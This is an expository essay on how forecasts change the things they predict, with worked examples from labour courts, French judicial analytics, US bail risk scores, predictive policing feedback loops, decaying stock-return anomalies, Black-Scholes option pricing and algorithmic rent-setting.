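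Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, ran an experiment with real cases in Mexico City's labour court, where most claimants are dismissed workers seeking severance pay. The two sides' average estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 147 per cent in the first phase and 120 per cent in the second. The researchers gave some parties personalised forecasts from models trained on past cases. In the first phase, this raised same-day settlements by 75 per cent. The published version reports that forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates.

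The forecasts worked only when the worker was present, and workers attended only 18 per cent of hearings. Their lawyers apparently didn't pass the information on. In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer or filed a claim, and more of them settled without suing. This is direct evidence that a forecast can change which cases people bring, but the models used facts such as wages and length of service, not the judge's identity.

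The experiment also shows how settlement can distort the record of judgments. About three and a half years later, workers in the first two phases whose cases had received forecasts were 6.7 per cent more likely than the control group to have settled, 7.3 per cent less likely to have lost in court and only 0.4 per cent less likely to have won. The forecasts therefore mostly removed cases that workers would have lost. Workers would win a larger share of the judgments left for retraining a model, even if the judges ruled exactly as before.

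American records can mislead in the opposite direction. Many private settlements appear in court files only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as losses for the plaintiff. Suppose ten similar claims each have a 60 per cent chance of success. Five settle privately, and the plaintiffs win three of the five that go to trial. The files show three wins and seven apparent losses, so a model retrained on them would forecast a 30 per cent chance of success. If both sides in the next such dispute believed this forecast, they would settle for between 22 and 38 instead of between 52 and 68, although neither the law nor the judges had changed.

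### Which disputes reach a judge

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes. When a case is clearly strong or clearly weak, both sides can predict roughly what a court would decide, so they settle. They are most likely to disagree about the outcome of close cases, so those are the ones that go to trial.

Judges with very different standards can have similar claimant win rates if the parties settle the cases whose outcomes they can predict. Suppose 100 disputes range in strength from 1 to 100. Judge A rules for the claimant whenever the strength is above 30, and judge B only when it is above 70. Both sides know which judge they have, and they settle every dispute except the 20 closest to that judge's threshold. Claimants then win about half of the remaining cases before either judge.

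| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who would win if all 100 disputes went to trial | 70 | 30 |
| Disputes that actually go to trial | 20 | 20 |
| Claimants who win at trial | 10 | 10 |

Judge A is much more generous to claimants, but they win half of the trials before either judge. The difference appears only in the settlements, which are often private. Albright's record may be an example. Patent owners had filed in his court in large numbers, but Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reports that they and the companies they accused won about equally often, which surprised many lawyers. Patent owners may still have got quicker trials or better settlements by choosing him.

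The prediction that claimants will win 50 per cent of trials depends on strong assumptions, including that both sides have equally good information and the same amount at stake. A defendant that knows privately that its case is strong will more often refuse to settle, so claimants will lose more of the trials. Lera and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the evidence supports selection but not a uniform win rate of 50 per cent.

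Their own data also raise a difficulty for the idea that clear cases settle most easily. Only about a quarter of the filings with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third for the least certain forecasts. A likely explanation is that many clear cases never involve bargaining, because the defendant doesn't respond or the judge dismisses a weak claim. Part of the pattern also follows from how uncertainty is measured, since the least certain forecast is one divided evenly among three outcomes, which gives settlement only a one-in-three chance.

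### Choosing cases to shape the law

Litigants sometimes choose a case for its effect on later ones. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model this in a common-law system, where lower courts must follow higher courts' precedents. They cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, a school segregation case that its organisers designed to undermine racial segregation more broadly.

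In the simplest version of the model, each dispute is a point on a line. A high court decides disputes by a fixed rule, but lower courts know only its past decisions. They decide each new dispute the way the high court decided the nearest earlier one, or rule for the claimant if it has decided none. A campaign group knows how the high court and the lower courts decide, and chooses which disputes to bring to the high court.

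Suppose the points run from 1 to 100. The group wants claimants to win at points up to 40 and lose above that, while the high court would let them win only up to 30.

1. With no precedents, claimants win everywhere, so the lower courts agree with the group on 40 of the 100 points.
2. If the group brings a dispute at 41, the high court rules against the claimant. This is now the only precedent, so claimants lose everywhere and the lower courts agree with the group on 60 points.
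3. If the group then brings a dispute at 30, the claimant wins. The lower courts now draw the line halfway between the two precedents, so claimants win up to 35. No further case can move that line any higher.
4. If the group had instead brought disputes at 30 and 51 from the start, the halfway line would have let claimants win up to 40, exactly as it wanted.

Under the better plan, claimants between 31 and 40 win, though all of them would lose if the high court heard their cases. The group achieves this by choosing which correct decisions the lower courts learn from, without misleading anyone. Bringing the dispute at 41 first was a mistake, even though it brought an immediate improvement. Dutz and colleagues show that a group may even need to bring a series of cases, each of which would make matters worse on its own.

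A group can also benefit from deliberately bringing a case it will lose. Suppose another group wants claimants to win only above 90, and the high court's rule is the exact opposite, so the group will lose every case it brings. If it brings a dispute at 95 and the claimant loses, the lower courts will rule against all claimants, which is what the group wants for 90 of the 100 points.

Dutz and colleagues acknowledge that we may not be able to learn anything about real American courts from such a simple model. A real campaign group can't be sure how a high court will rule, and its opponents can bring cases of their own. Those opponents can also offer a claimant enough money to settle before the court sets a precedent that harms them, which puts the claimant's interests in conflict with the group's.

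The same tactics could influence forecasting software, because it also learns from decided cases. In Lera and colleagues' model, each of the five most informative features was a win rate for plaintiffs in the most similar earlier cases. An insurer or large employer that settles its weak cases and fights its strong ones will lower those win rates. Later claimants who consult the forecast may then accept smaller settlements or decide not to sue.

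## Do judges and police follow the forecasts they are given?

Litigants who act on forecasts can change which cases reach a judge. If the judge also sees a forecast, it can change the ruling. Suppose a judge would have awarded €20,000 for an injury, and software shows that courts usually award €30,000 for similar ones. The judge may conform by moving towards that figure, perhaps to €25,000, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. The judge may instead resist by considering the figure and rejecting it, and may go below €20,000 to avoid being swayed. Or the judge may ignore the forecast, either by never opening the software or by giving the result no weight.

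Some judges who award the forecast €30,000 would have chosen that amount anyway, so the award alone does not prove that a judge conformed. Researchers also need to know what the judge thought before seeing the forecast, or to compare similar cases with and without one. The French studies use the first method, on a very small scale, and the American studies of bail and sentencing use the second.

### French judges try the software

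In spring 2017, judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested software from Predictice, a French company, that estimated how much courts would award. The Justice Ministry concluded that the software needed marked improvement and added nothing to the research tools judges already had, according to a written answer reproduced in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2022). For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (2019), Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed four of the judges who took part. One judge had greeted the company's representative by saying that the nightmare had arrived, but some of the problems were mundane, such as court computers too old to display the software properly.

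A later trial shows more clearly how judges reacted. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, report research from 2020 to 2024 for the IERDJ, a French public institute that funds research on law and justice. For about five months, family judges in a large city could use JurisData Analytics, which searched some 10,000 decisions and calculated statistics on the amounts awarded. The judges used it mainly for the payment one spouse may owe the other after a divorce to offset a gap in living standards.

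The judges had agreed to use the software as much as they could, but they often ignored it. Two never used it because they lacked time, and the heaviest users tried it on about ten cases each. Judges saw no need for it in simple cases. In unusual cases, each search criterion they added left fewer comparable decisions, and often none.

Some judges looked up a figure after reaching a view, to check that their view was reasonable. One thought it absurd that a father was paying more than €3,000 a month for an 11-year-old with no special expenses. The highest payment she could find was €1,500, for a child with costly hobbies, and she cut the father's payment substantially. The search made her more confident, but she already suspected that the payment was too high, so it is hard to say how much the search changed the result.

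Another judge looked up divorces between a very well-paid husband and a wife who had stayed at home. She disagreed with the reasoning she read and set an amount outside the range she found. The judge who had cut the father's payment noticed that she was tempted to see what other judges had awarded before thinking a case through when she was short of time. She still looked, but reminded herself to do her own reasoning. Her account suggests that conformity depends partly on workload, and a short trial with willing volunteers may understate that effect.

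Hyde and colleagues contrast these divorces with personal injury cases, where an earlier trial used the same software. Injury law divides harm into standard categories, so closely matching cases are easier to find and harder to dismiss. One judge was unsure whether to award anything to a mechanic who had been hurt in a street fight and wanted €25,000. He found an appeal ruling from Martinique that had awarded a few hundred euros on similarly thin evidence. He followed its reasoning but awarded €2,000.

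The study found that such tools had not yet affected French case law as a whole, mainly because they covered too few lower-court decisions to show reliable trends. Their coverage was due to grow as the number of decisions published each year rose from about 15,000 to about 3 million.

### When an average becomes a norm

Many critics worry less about any single ruling than about judges repeatedly consulting an average that their own rulings help set. Suppose three judges would award €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000 for the same injury. The software's database contains too many serious cases, so it shows an average of €30,000 instead of €20,000. Each judge moves their award halfway towards that figure, and the company then retrains the software on the new awards.

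| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards without software | €10,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| First round, software shows €30,000 | €20,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 | €25,000 |
| Second round, judges still hold their original views | €17,500 | €22,500 | €27,500 | €22,500 |
| Second round, judges now regard their last award as right | €22,500 | €25,000 | €27,500 | €25,000 |

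If the judges keep their original views, the average drifts back towards €20,000 and the error fades. If they come to regard their latest awards as correct, the average stays at €25,000 permanently and the awards cluster around it. The error would then not show up in retraining, and the judges' agreement would look like evidence that €25,000 was right.

The counterargument is that judges treat people unfairly when they disagree about identical cases, and that software can reduce the unfairness. In the example, the gap between the strictest and most generous judge halves in the first round. One family judge told the researchers that he might award €28,000 on a Monday and €15,000 for the same case on a Tuesday. Judges also found by chance that a nearby appeal court normally refused these payments after marriages of less than ten years, while they favoured a threshold of five years.

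French judges were trying to make their awards more consistent long before such software existed. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe a national guide to injury awards and a spreadsheet that appeal judges had built to set compensation for unfair dismissal by age and length of service. Some of the judges refused to share the spreadsheet with lawyers. Judges also worried about the "lazy judge" who would just copy the figure.

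More consistent awards are fairer if the awards had differed only because different judges heard the cases. But one family judge thought the most important fact in a divorce was often how much of her pension the wife had lost, and none of the available tools calculated this. A judge who moved towards the average in such a case would be ignoring a good reason to depart from it. In France, the Cour de cassation partly guards against this by overturning awards that rest on an unofficial scale without assessing the individual's loss. An official working group on published judgments has also recommended that judges give their reasons when they knowingly depart from earlier decisions.

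The French state tried to build an injury scale of its own. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) authorised the Justice Ministry to process court data for two years to develop an algorithm called DataJust. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, one aim was to see whether an indicative scale was possible for harm such as pain, which has no market price. Slides from the Ministère de la Justice (2022) list the data that six legal annotators worked on, including what victims asked for, what the other side offered and what the judge awarded.

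ActuIA, a French trade publication, reported that the ministry abandoned DataJust in January 2022, before the two years were up. In a written question, *Justice prédictive DataJust*, the opposition deputy Hetzel (2022) asked how much the project had cost and why the ministry apparently wanted to keep data that the decree required it to delete. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

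Official interest has since moved away from predicting rulings. *L'IA au service de la justice*, a 2025 strategy report from the Ministère de la Justice, recommends AI for research, summaries and drafting. It advises against work on predicting rulings, except to expose the limits of such predictions and counter their harms. The Cour de cassation (2025) found no need for decision aids among its own judges. But drafting tools that retrieve similar cases could also make rulings more like past ones, and the court's report acknowledges that help with drafting may affect the decision.

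### Bail and sentencing scores in American courts

American courts have used forecasts far more widely. Before trial, a risk score uses facts such as age, past convictions and missed hearings to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. At sentencing, a similar score estimates the chance of reoffending.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson used more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky to compare decisions before and after a law that took effect in June 2011. The law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could override this by giving a reason.

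Judges immediately set many more bonds that required no payment, but the share of defendants released before trial rose by only a few percentage points. One reason is that many people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only 29 per cent were. The effect faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and arrests before trial rose slightly, and the law did not reduce racial disparities in detention.

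Virginia introduced a score in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. Those who scored below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, and examined how sentences changed after the score was introduced. People with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones. But neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably overall, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

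The Virginia judges had a reason to depart from the scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants scored badly, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment without increasing crime, but would have locked up many more young people. A judge who ignores a forecast may therefore accept that it is accurate but think the sentence should depend on something else.

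The Kentucky and Virginia results could in principle reflect other changes made at the same time. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by deciding at random whether the judge would see a defendant's score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that seeing the score and its recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that relying on the score alone would have made them less accurate. By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that in another bail system 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. The benefit of a score therefore seems to vary with the court, and a rule that judges must always follow it would stop the best judges from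 correcting it.

### What detention hides and what it causes

Both kinds of study lack records of what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and judges release 60 of them, of whom 12 are arrested again. The arrest rate among those released is 20 per cent. The rate if all 100 had been released could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the 40 detained defendants would have been arrested, to 52 per cent, if all of them would have been.

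The records alone cannot narrow this range, because the answer depends on why judges detained those 40 people. If the 40 couldn't afford bail, they may resemble the 60 who went free. If judges noticed threats or other warning signs that the score left out, the 40 were probably more dangerous than the 60, and a model trained only on released people would make dangerous defendants look safer than they are.

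Detention can also change the outcome the score is supposed to predict. A few weeks in jail can cost someone a job or a home, and people in jail are under pressure to plead guilty to get out. The best causal estimate comes from *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, 2018). Courts in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade assigned cases to bail judges more or less at random, and some judges were much stricter than others, so similar defendants had different chances of detention depending on their judge.

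Detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly through guilty pleas. It lowered the chance of another arrest before the case ended by about 19 points, since people in jail have little opportunity to offend, but raised the chance of one afterwards by about 12 points. The two effects on arrests roughly cancelled out, leaving no detectable net effect on future crime. These figures apply only to defendants whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient judge would release.

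In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson compared people charged with minor offences in Houston. Those who were detained faced about 30 per cent more new felony charges over the next 18 months than similar people who were released. The comparison is weaker evidence about cause because it relies mainly on statistical adjustment for differences between the two groups, but it is consistent with the findings on later arrests in Philadelphia and Miami.

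A high score that leads to detention can therefore be self-defeating while the person is in jail and self-fulfilling afterwards. Detention can also raise the person's next score. Someone who can't pay $500 bail may plead guilty to go home, and the conviction will count towards a new score if police arrest them again. If someone else did the same thing but could pay bail, and the prosecutor later dropped the case, their score after a new arrest will be lower.

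### Scores that outlive the old rules

A risk score trained on data from before a bail reform reflects what happened under the old system. Reforms often come with text reminders, help with transport or support services that make people more likely to return to court. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call forecasts that ignore these changes "zombie predictions", because they apply the old system's risks to the new one.

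Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah report in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text reminders cut missed hearings by 21 per cent among people in New York City with a court summons for a minor offence. Suppose 30 per cent of people with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders work equally well for them. The true rate falls to about 24 per cent, but the score is still read as a 30 per cent risk. A judge who detains everyone above 25 per cent will detain the whole group, though its members now fall below that limit. Since nobody in the group is released, no new records will reveal the mistake.

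Reform can make old risk scores too low as well as too high. If judges start releasing people whom they previously detained because of threats or other warning signs, the rearrest rate at a given score can rise. Old scores overstate risk when the reform makes each person more likely to succeed after release, and that improvement outweighs any change in who gets released. To check a score, a court must release some people with that score and record what they do under the new rules.

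### Predictive policing

Police forecasts can produce the same kind of gap in the records, because officers find crime only where they go. But they don't always go where the software suggests. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated a predictive policing experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant fall in property crime. It also found that police districts had implemented the programme inconsistently. French gendarmes who tried software called PredVol in 2016 found that it mostly pointed to places they already knew.

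When officers do follow the software, their own records can skew its forecasts. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn of coloured balls to model how this happens in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, one officer patrols either district A or district B each day, and crime is equally common in both.

1. Put one red ball in the urn for district A and one black ball for district B.
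2. Each morning, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that district and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. If not, leave the urn as it is.
4. Repeat the next day.

The first find is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so A gets two-thirds of the patrols and the next find has a two-thirds chance of being there too. A second find in A raises its share to three-quarters, while officers miss the crimes in B that would have balanced the count.

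Each new ball changes the patrol share less than the one before, so the share eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. There is therefore a one-in-five chance that one of the two identical districts ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols.

If the urn starts with many balls, the final proportions stay close to the initial ones. Ensign and colleagues took their starting numbers from two parts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Even if crime had been equal in the two areas, the software would have kept sending about 62 per cent of patrols to the first indefinitely, because police would have found new incidents in the same proportions as the old records.

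When two districts have equal crime, this urn preserves the effects of early luck or past policing, but patrols don't necessarily all end up in one district. They eventually do if the department discards old records. Suppose it keeps only the latest ten finds. Sooner or later, ten in a row will come from the same district. The other district then has no balls left in the urn, so no officer goes there again, even though it has just as much crime.

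Ensign and colleagues prove that if one area has more crime than the other, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent, even if the department never discards old finds. This can take a very long time when the difference is small. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, and each area starts with one ball, B would need tens of billions of finds to reach a 90 per cent share, ignoring luck. The process is much faster when the crime rates differ more and old finds are discarded quickly. In a simulation of the two Oakland areas, the researchers used estimates of actual drug use as the crime rates and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing each day. All the patrols ended up in the first area, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the crime.

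Calls from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where officers are. If calls and crimes found by patrols count equally, and both match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60 per cent of the patrols. That is much closer to the correct share of 56.7 per cent, but still too high.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records before they reach the software. After each find, the department picks a district at random, using the same odds it used to assign the patrol, and records the find only if this second pick is the other district. Suppose district A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and district B gets the rest, and officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to either district. They make 90 finds in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the finds from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each on average.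 It could instead keep every find and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, which uses more of the data.

The correction worked in the urn simulations. Ensign and colleagues also tested it on PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime from past incidents much as seismologists forecast aftershocks. The corrected forecasts stayed near the right shares but remained noisy. The method also needs some patrols in every district, because no weighting can account for crimes in a district that officers never visit.

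A more serious limit is that the model assumes finds per visit reflect the amount of crime. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers in A stop more people and so find crime on 15 per cent of visits, compared with 10 per cent in B. The corrected urn settles at 60 per cent for A, because the correction adjusts for how often officers visit but not for what they do there. Reports from residents can also be skewed if people in one area trust the police less. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. If they do, sending more officers to A could lower its crime rate and make the forecast self-defeating.

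Evidence from real patrols is limited. Police in Los Angeles used PredPol's maps on some randomly chosen days and human analysts' maps on others. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between the two sets of days. Two of these researchers had helped to found PredPol. Both sets of maps were also based on police records, so they could have had the same bias. To detect such a bias, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, such as the health survey behind the Oakland estimates of drug use.

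## What happens to a market forecast once traders act on it?

A trader who ignores a good forecast leaves a profit for other traders, whereas a judge who ignores one loses nothing personally. Suppose a published study finds that a certain kind of share, now trading at $100, sells for $102 on average a month later, while other shares don't rise. Traders who read the study buy these shares now, which pushes up the price. They stop when the remaining gain no longer covers their trading costs. If trading costs 50 cents a share, the price rises to about $101.50, and the predicted return falls from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

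The forecast was accurate until people believed it and traded on it. A smaller return can persist after publication because trading costs would cancel the profit from exploiting it. If traders then decided that the pattern had disappeared and stopped buying, it would reappear, just as tax evasion rises again when audits stop.

### Published patterns that fade

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. The predictors included a company's size, its recent share price gains and its accounting ratios. For most of them, the researchers ranked all shares by the predictor each month, bought the fifth that should do best and sold short the fifth that should do worst. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls.)

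| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years that the original study covered | 0.582% | – |
| After the study's data ended but before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls compare each predictor with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages.

The main rival explanation is data mining. Researchers who try hundreds of variables will find some that predicted past returns by luck, and these will fail on new data whether or not anyone publishes them. The gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, helps to separate the two explanations. Predictors found by luck should already fail during this gap, when most traders have not yet read the paper. Some traders do see early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent fall during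 this gap as the most that data mining can explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to publication.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened every pattern. But when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with one another in the same month, publication was still associated with a 53 per cent fall in returns. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers concentrated more on those predicted to do badly. The returns on a newly published predictor also moved more closely with those on other published predictors, as they would if the same funds were trading them all.

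Returns did not fall in the first year after a study's data ended, although any part of them due to luck should have disappeared immediately. They then fell before publication, stayed at about that level for two years after it, and dropped further in the third and fourth years. The estimates for single years are noisy, but they fit gradual learning by traders better than a sudden reaction to publication.

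Some of the return may never fade. If certain shares pay more because they are riskier, investors who dislike the risk will keep avoiding them even when they know about the higher return. Trading costs preserve other patterns. McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication stayed higher for predictors that relied on volatile or thinly traded shares, where acting on the forecast is expensive.

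Later researchers disagree about how much of the original evidence was luck. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 patterns with methods that give less weight to tiny companies, and about 65 per cent failed an ordinary test of statistical significance. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers the typical published return by only 12 per cent, which would leave traders responsible for more of the decline. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, measured the fall in returns relative to their volatility. The year of publication alone explained 30 per cent of the variation between patterns, and each later year added 5 percentage points to the fall. Either trading or data mining could explain this, because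 the money invested in such patterns and the number of variables researchers had tried both grew over time. The other important variables pointed to data mining.

*Anomalies across the Globe* (Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, 2020) tracked 241 patterns used to predict stock returns in 39 markets. The profits from trading on them fell reliably after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, so publication may matter only where traders with enough capital can act on it at low cost. A pattern that keeps working abroad is also hard to dismiss as an accident of American data.

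### An option formula that traders adopted

Traders can also move prices towards a forecast. The standard example is option pricing. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton worked out a formula for what this right should cost, and a small example can show the idea behind it.

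1. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month. A call option with a strike price of $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. Ignore interest.
2. Buy half a share for $50, borrowing $45 of the money. Next month, after repaying the loan, you have $10 if the share rises and nothing if it falls.
3. This is exactly what the option pays, and it cost you $5, so the option should cost $5 too.
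4. If the option trades at $6, a trader can sell it, spend $5 on the half share and keep $1 without risk. Enough traders doing this will push the price down to $5.

The chance that the share will rise appears nowhere in this argument. Black, Scholes and Merton extended it to a share whose price moves continuously, with the trader adjusting the holding all the time. For a call option on a share that pays no dividends, the result is

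C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on safe loans. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The remaining input, σ, is the share's volatility, meaning how much its price varies over a year, and traders have to estimate it.

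They can also run the formula backwards to find an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that would produce the price at which the option actually trades. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

Black and Scholes published their option-pricing formula in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. It fitted prices poorly at first. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that early Chicago prices were further from the formula than prices in the earlier, informal New York market had been. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between prices and the formula had become too small to matter economically.

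MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that traders' use of the Black-Scholes formula helped to close the gap between its prices and market prices. Fischer Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones as a hedge, which drew the options' implied volatilities together.

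The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumed that traders could borrow freely, but American rules limited how much they could borrow to buy shares. Regulators relaxed the limit for option dealers whose holdings stayed close to the hedge given by the formula. A lawyer for the exchange told MacKenzie that the theory had also ended the complaint that options were gambling, which helped the market grow and made trading cheaper.

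### Used, truer or falser

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, names these effects. Generic performativity means only that people use a model, whether or not their use has any effect. In effective performativity, using the model changes what happens. MacKenzie calls this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the change makes the market more like the model, and counterperformativity when it makes the market less like the model.

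De Unánue and Sobrino (*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, 2026) apply this scheme to software that governments use to set priorities, such as which cases a prosecutor should pursue first. They claim that such systems are at least effectively performative once deployed. This is too strong as a general rule, because some of the French judges who had forecasting software never opened it.

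MacKenzie does not think that any formula could have made itself true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, people who bought options at those prices would have kept losing money, and other traders would have profited from the error. This makes the case different from Merton's bank run, in which a false rumour was enough. (Robert Merton the sociologist was the father of Robert C. Merton the economist.)

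The good fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the main American share index fell by about 20 per cent in a day. The formula assumes that large price changes are extremely rare. MacKenzie cites a calculation that, on this assumption, the chance of the day's fall in index futures (contracts to trade the index at a later date) was one in 10¹⁶⁰. After the crash, options that protect against a large fall became persistently more expensive than the formula implied. Implied volatility now varied with the strike price, a pattern that traders call the skew.

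The theory may have contributed to the crash. In the 1980s, many pension funds bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory that limited a fund's losses by selling shares or index futures as prices fell. The strategy was based on the assumption that these sales would not move prices. If insured funds respond to each fall by selling enough to cause another half as large, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to a total of 2 per cent. If each new fall were as large as the one before, the selling would never stop.

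In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title term only for cases like this, where using a model undermines its assumptions. An official inquiry headed by Nicholas Brady found that portfolio insurance had added to the selling on 19 October. But stock markets also crashed in many countries where few funds used portfolio insurance, so it cannot fully explain the crash.

### Did the formula do it?

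MacKenzie argues that if the formula had simply been correct, and traders had taken a few years to learn this, prices would not have moved away from it after 1987. That counts against the idea that prices steadily became more accurate, but it doesn't show that traders' use of the formula caused the better fit in the 1970s. A market that was busier and cheaper to trade in might have priced options more accurately anyway. MacKenzie accepts that comparing prices before and after people adopted a model cannot prove what caused the change.

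The sceptic's best evidence comes from the 1870s. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) collected the prices at which New York brokers offered options a century before the formula existed. Brokers charged a standard $1 a share plus commission and varied the strike price instead. Even so, the main patterns in implied volatility, including the skew, were the same as in the early 2000s. Traders therefore didn't need the formula to price options much as modern traders do, and the skew did not first appear in 1987.

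Option prices had fallen, however. For a share with a true volatility of 30 per cent, Mixon estimates that the implied volatility of a one-month option fell from 54 per cent in the 1870s to 36 per cent on a modern exchange. On a $100 share, ignoring interest, the option's price would fall from about $6.20 to $4.10, compared with a formula price of about $3.50. The gap between implied and actual volatility narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes the narrowing mainly to the exchange and partly to the model.

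This evidence conflicts with MacKenzie's account less than it seems to. Mixon mainly explains why options became cheaper overall, whereas Black's sheets helped traders compare options on the same share. The formula could have evened out those relative prices even if competition on the exchange lowered the general level. In *On Performativity*, Brisset (2017) argues that the model never became self-fulfilling at all, because the 1987 crash showed that the financial world had never matched the theory behind it. But this is a demanding standard, since a formula can move prices towards those it predicts for a decade while being wrong about crashes. The evidence fits a partial and temporary effect of this kind.

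### Software that recommends rents

Option traders who used the formula were competing to correct one another's prices. When sellers share a forecast, it may instead help them keep prices up. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords of large apartment buildings. For years it used confidential rent and lease data from competing landlords. When landlords follow the recommendations, they change the rents that the software uses to make its next recommendations.

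To see how this could raise rents, suppose landlords acting alone would charge $1,500 and the software always recommends 2 per cent more than the local average. Some landlords follow its recommendations, and the rest keep charging $1,500.

| Share of landlords who follow the software | Recommended rent | Average rent once it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,538 | $1,508 |
| 50% | $1,561 | $1,531 |
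| 80% | $1,663 | $1,630 |

The same recommendation raises rents far more when most landlords follow it, because each increase raises the average on which the next recommendation depends. The real software is more complicated and also estimates demand. A landlord who overcharges will have empty flats unless competitors also overcharge.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings whose managers had adopted pricing software with others in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Adopters raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, which a good demand forecast alone would lead a landlord to do. But their prices fitted coordination between adopters better than independent competition. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that this coordination cost about $25 a month for each affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic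 Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated about $70. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would otherwise have charged, which helps explain the large difference.

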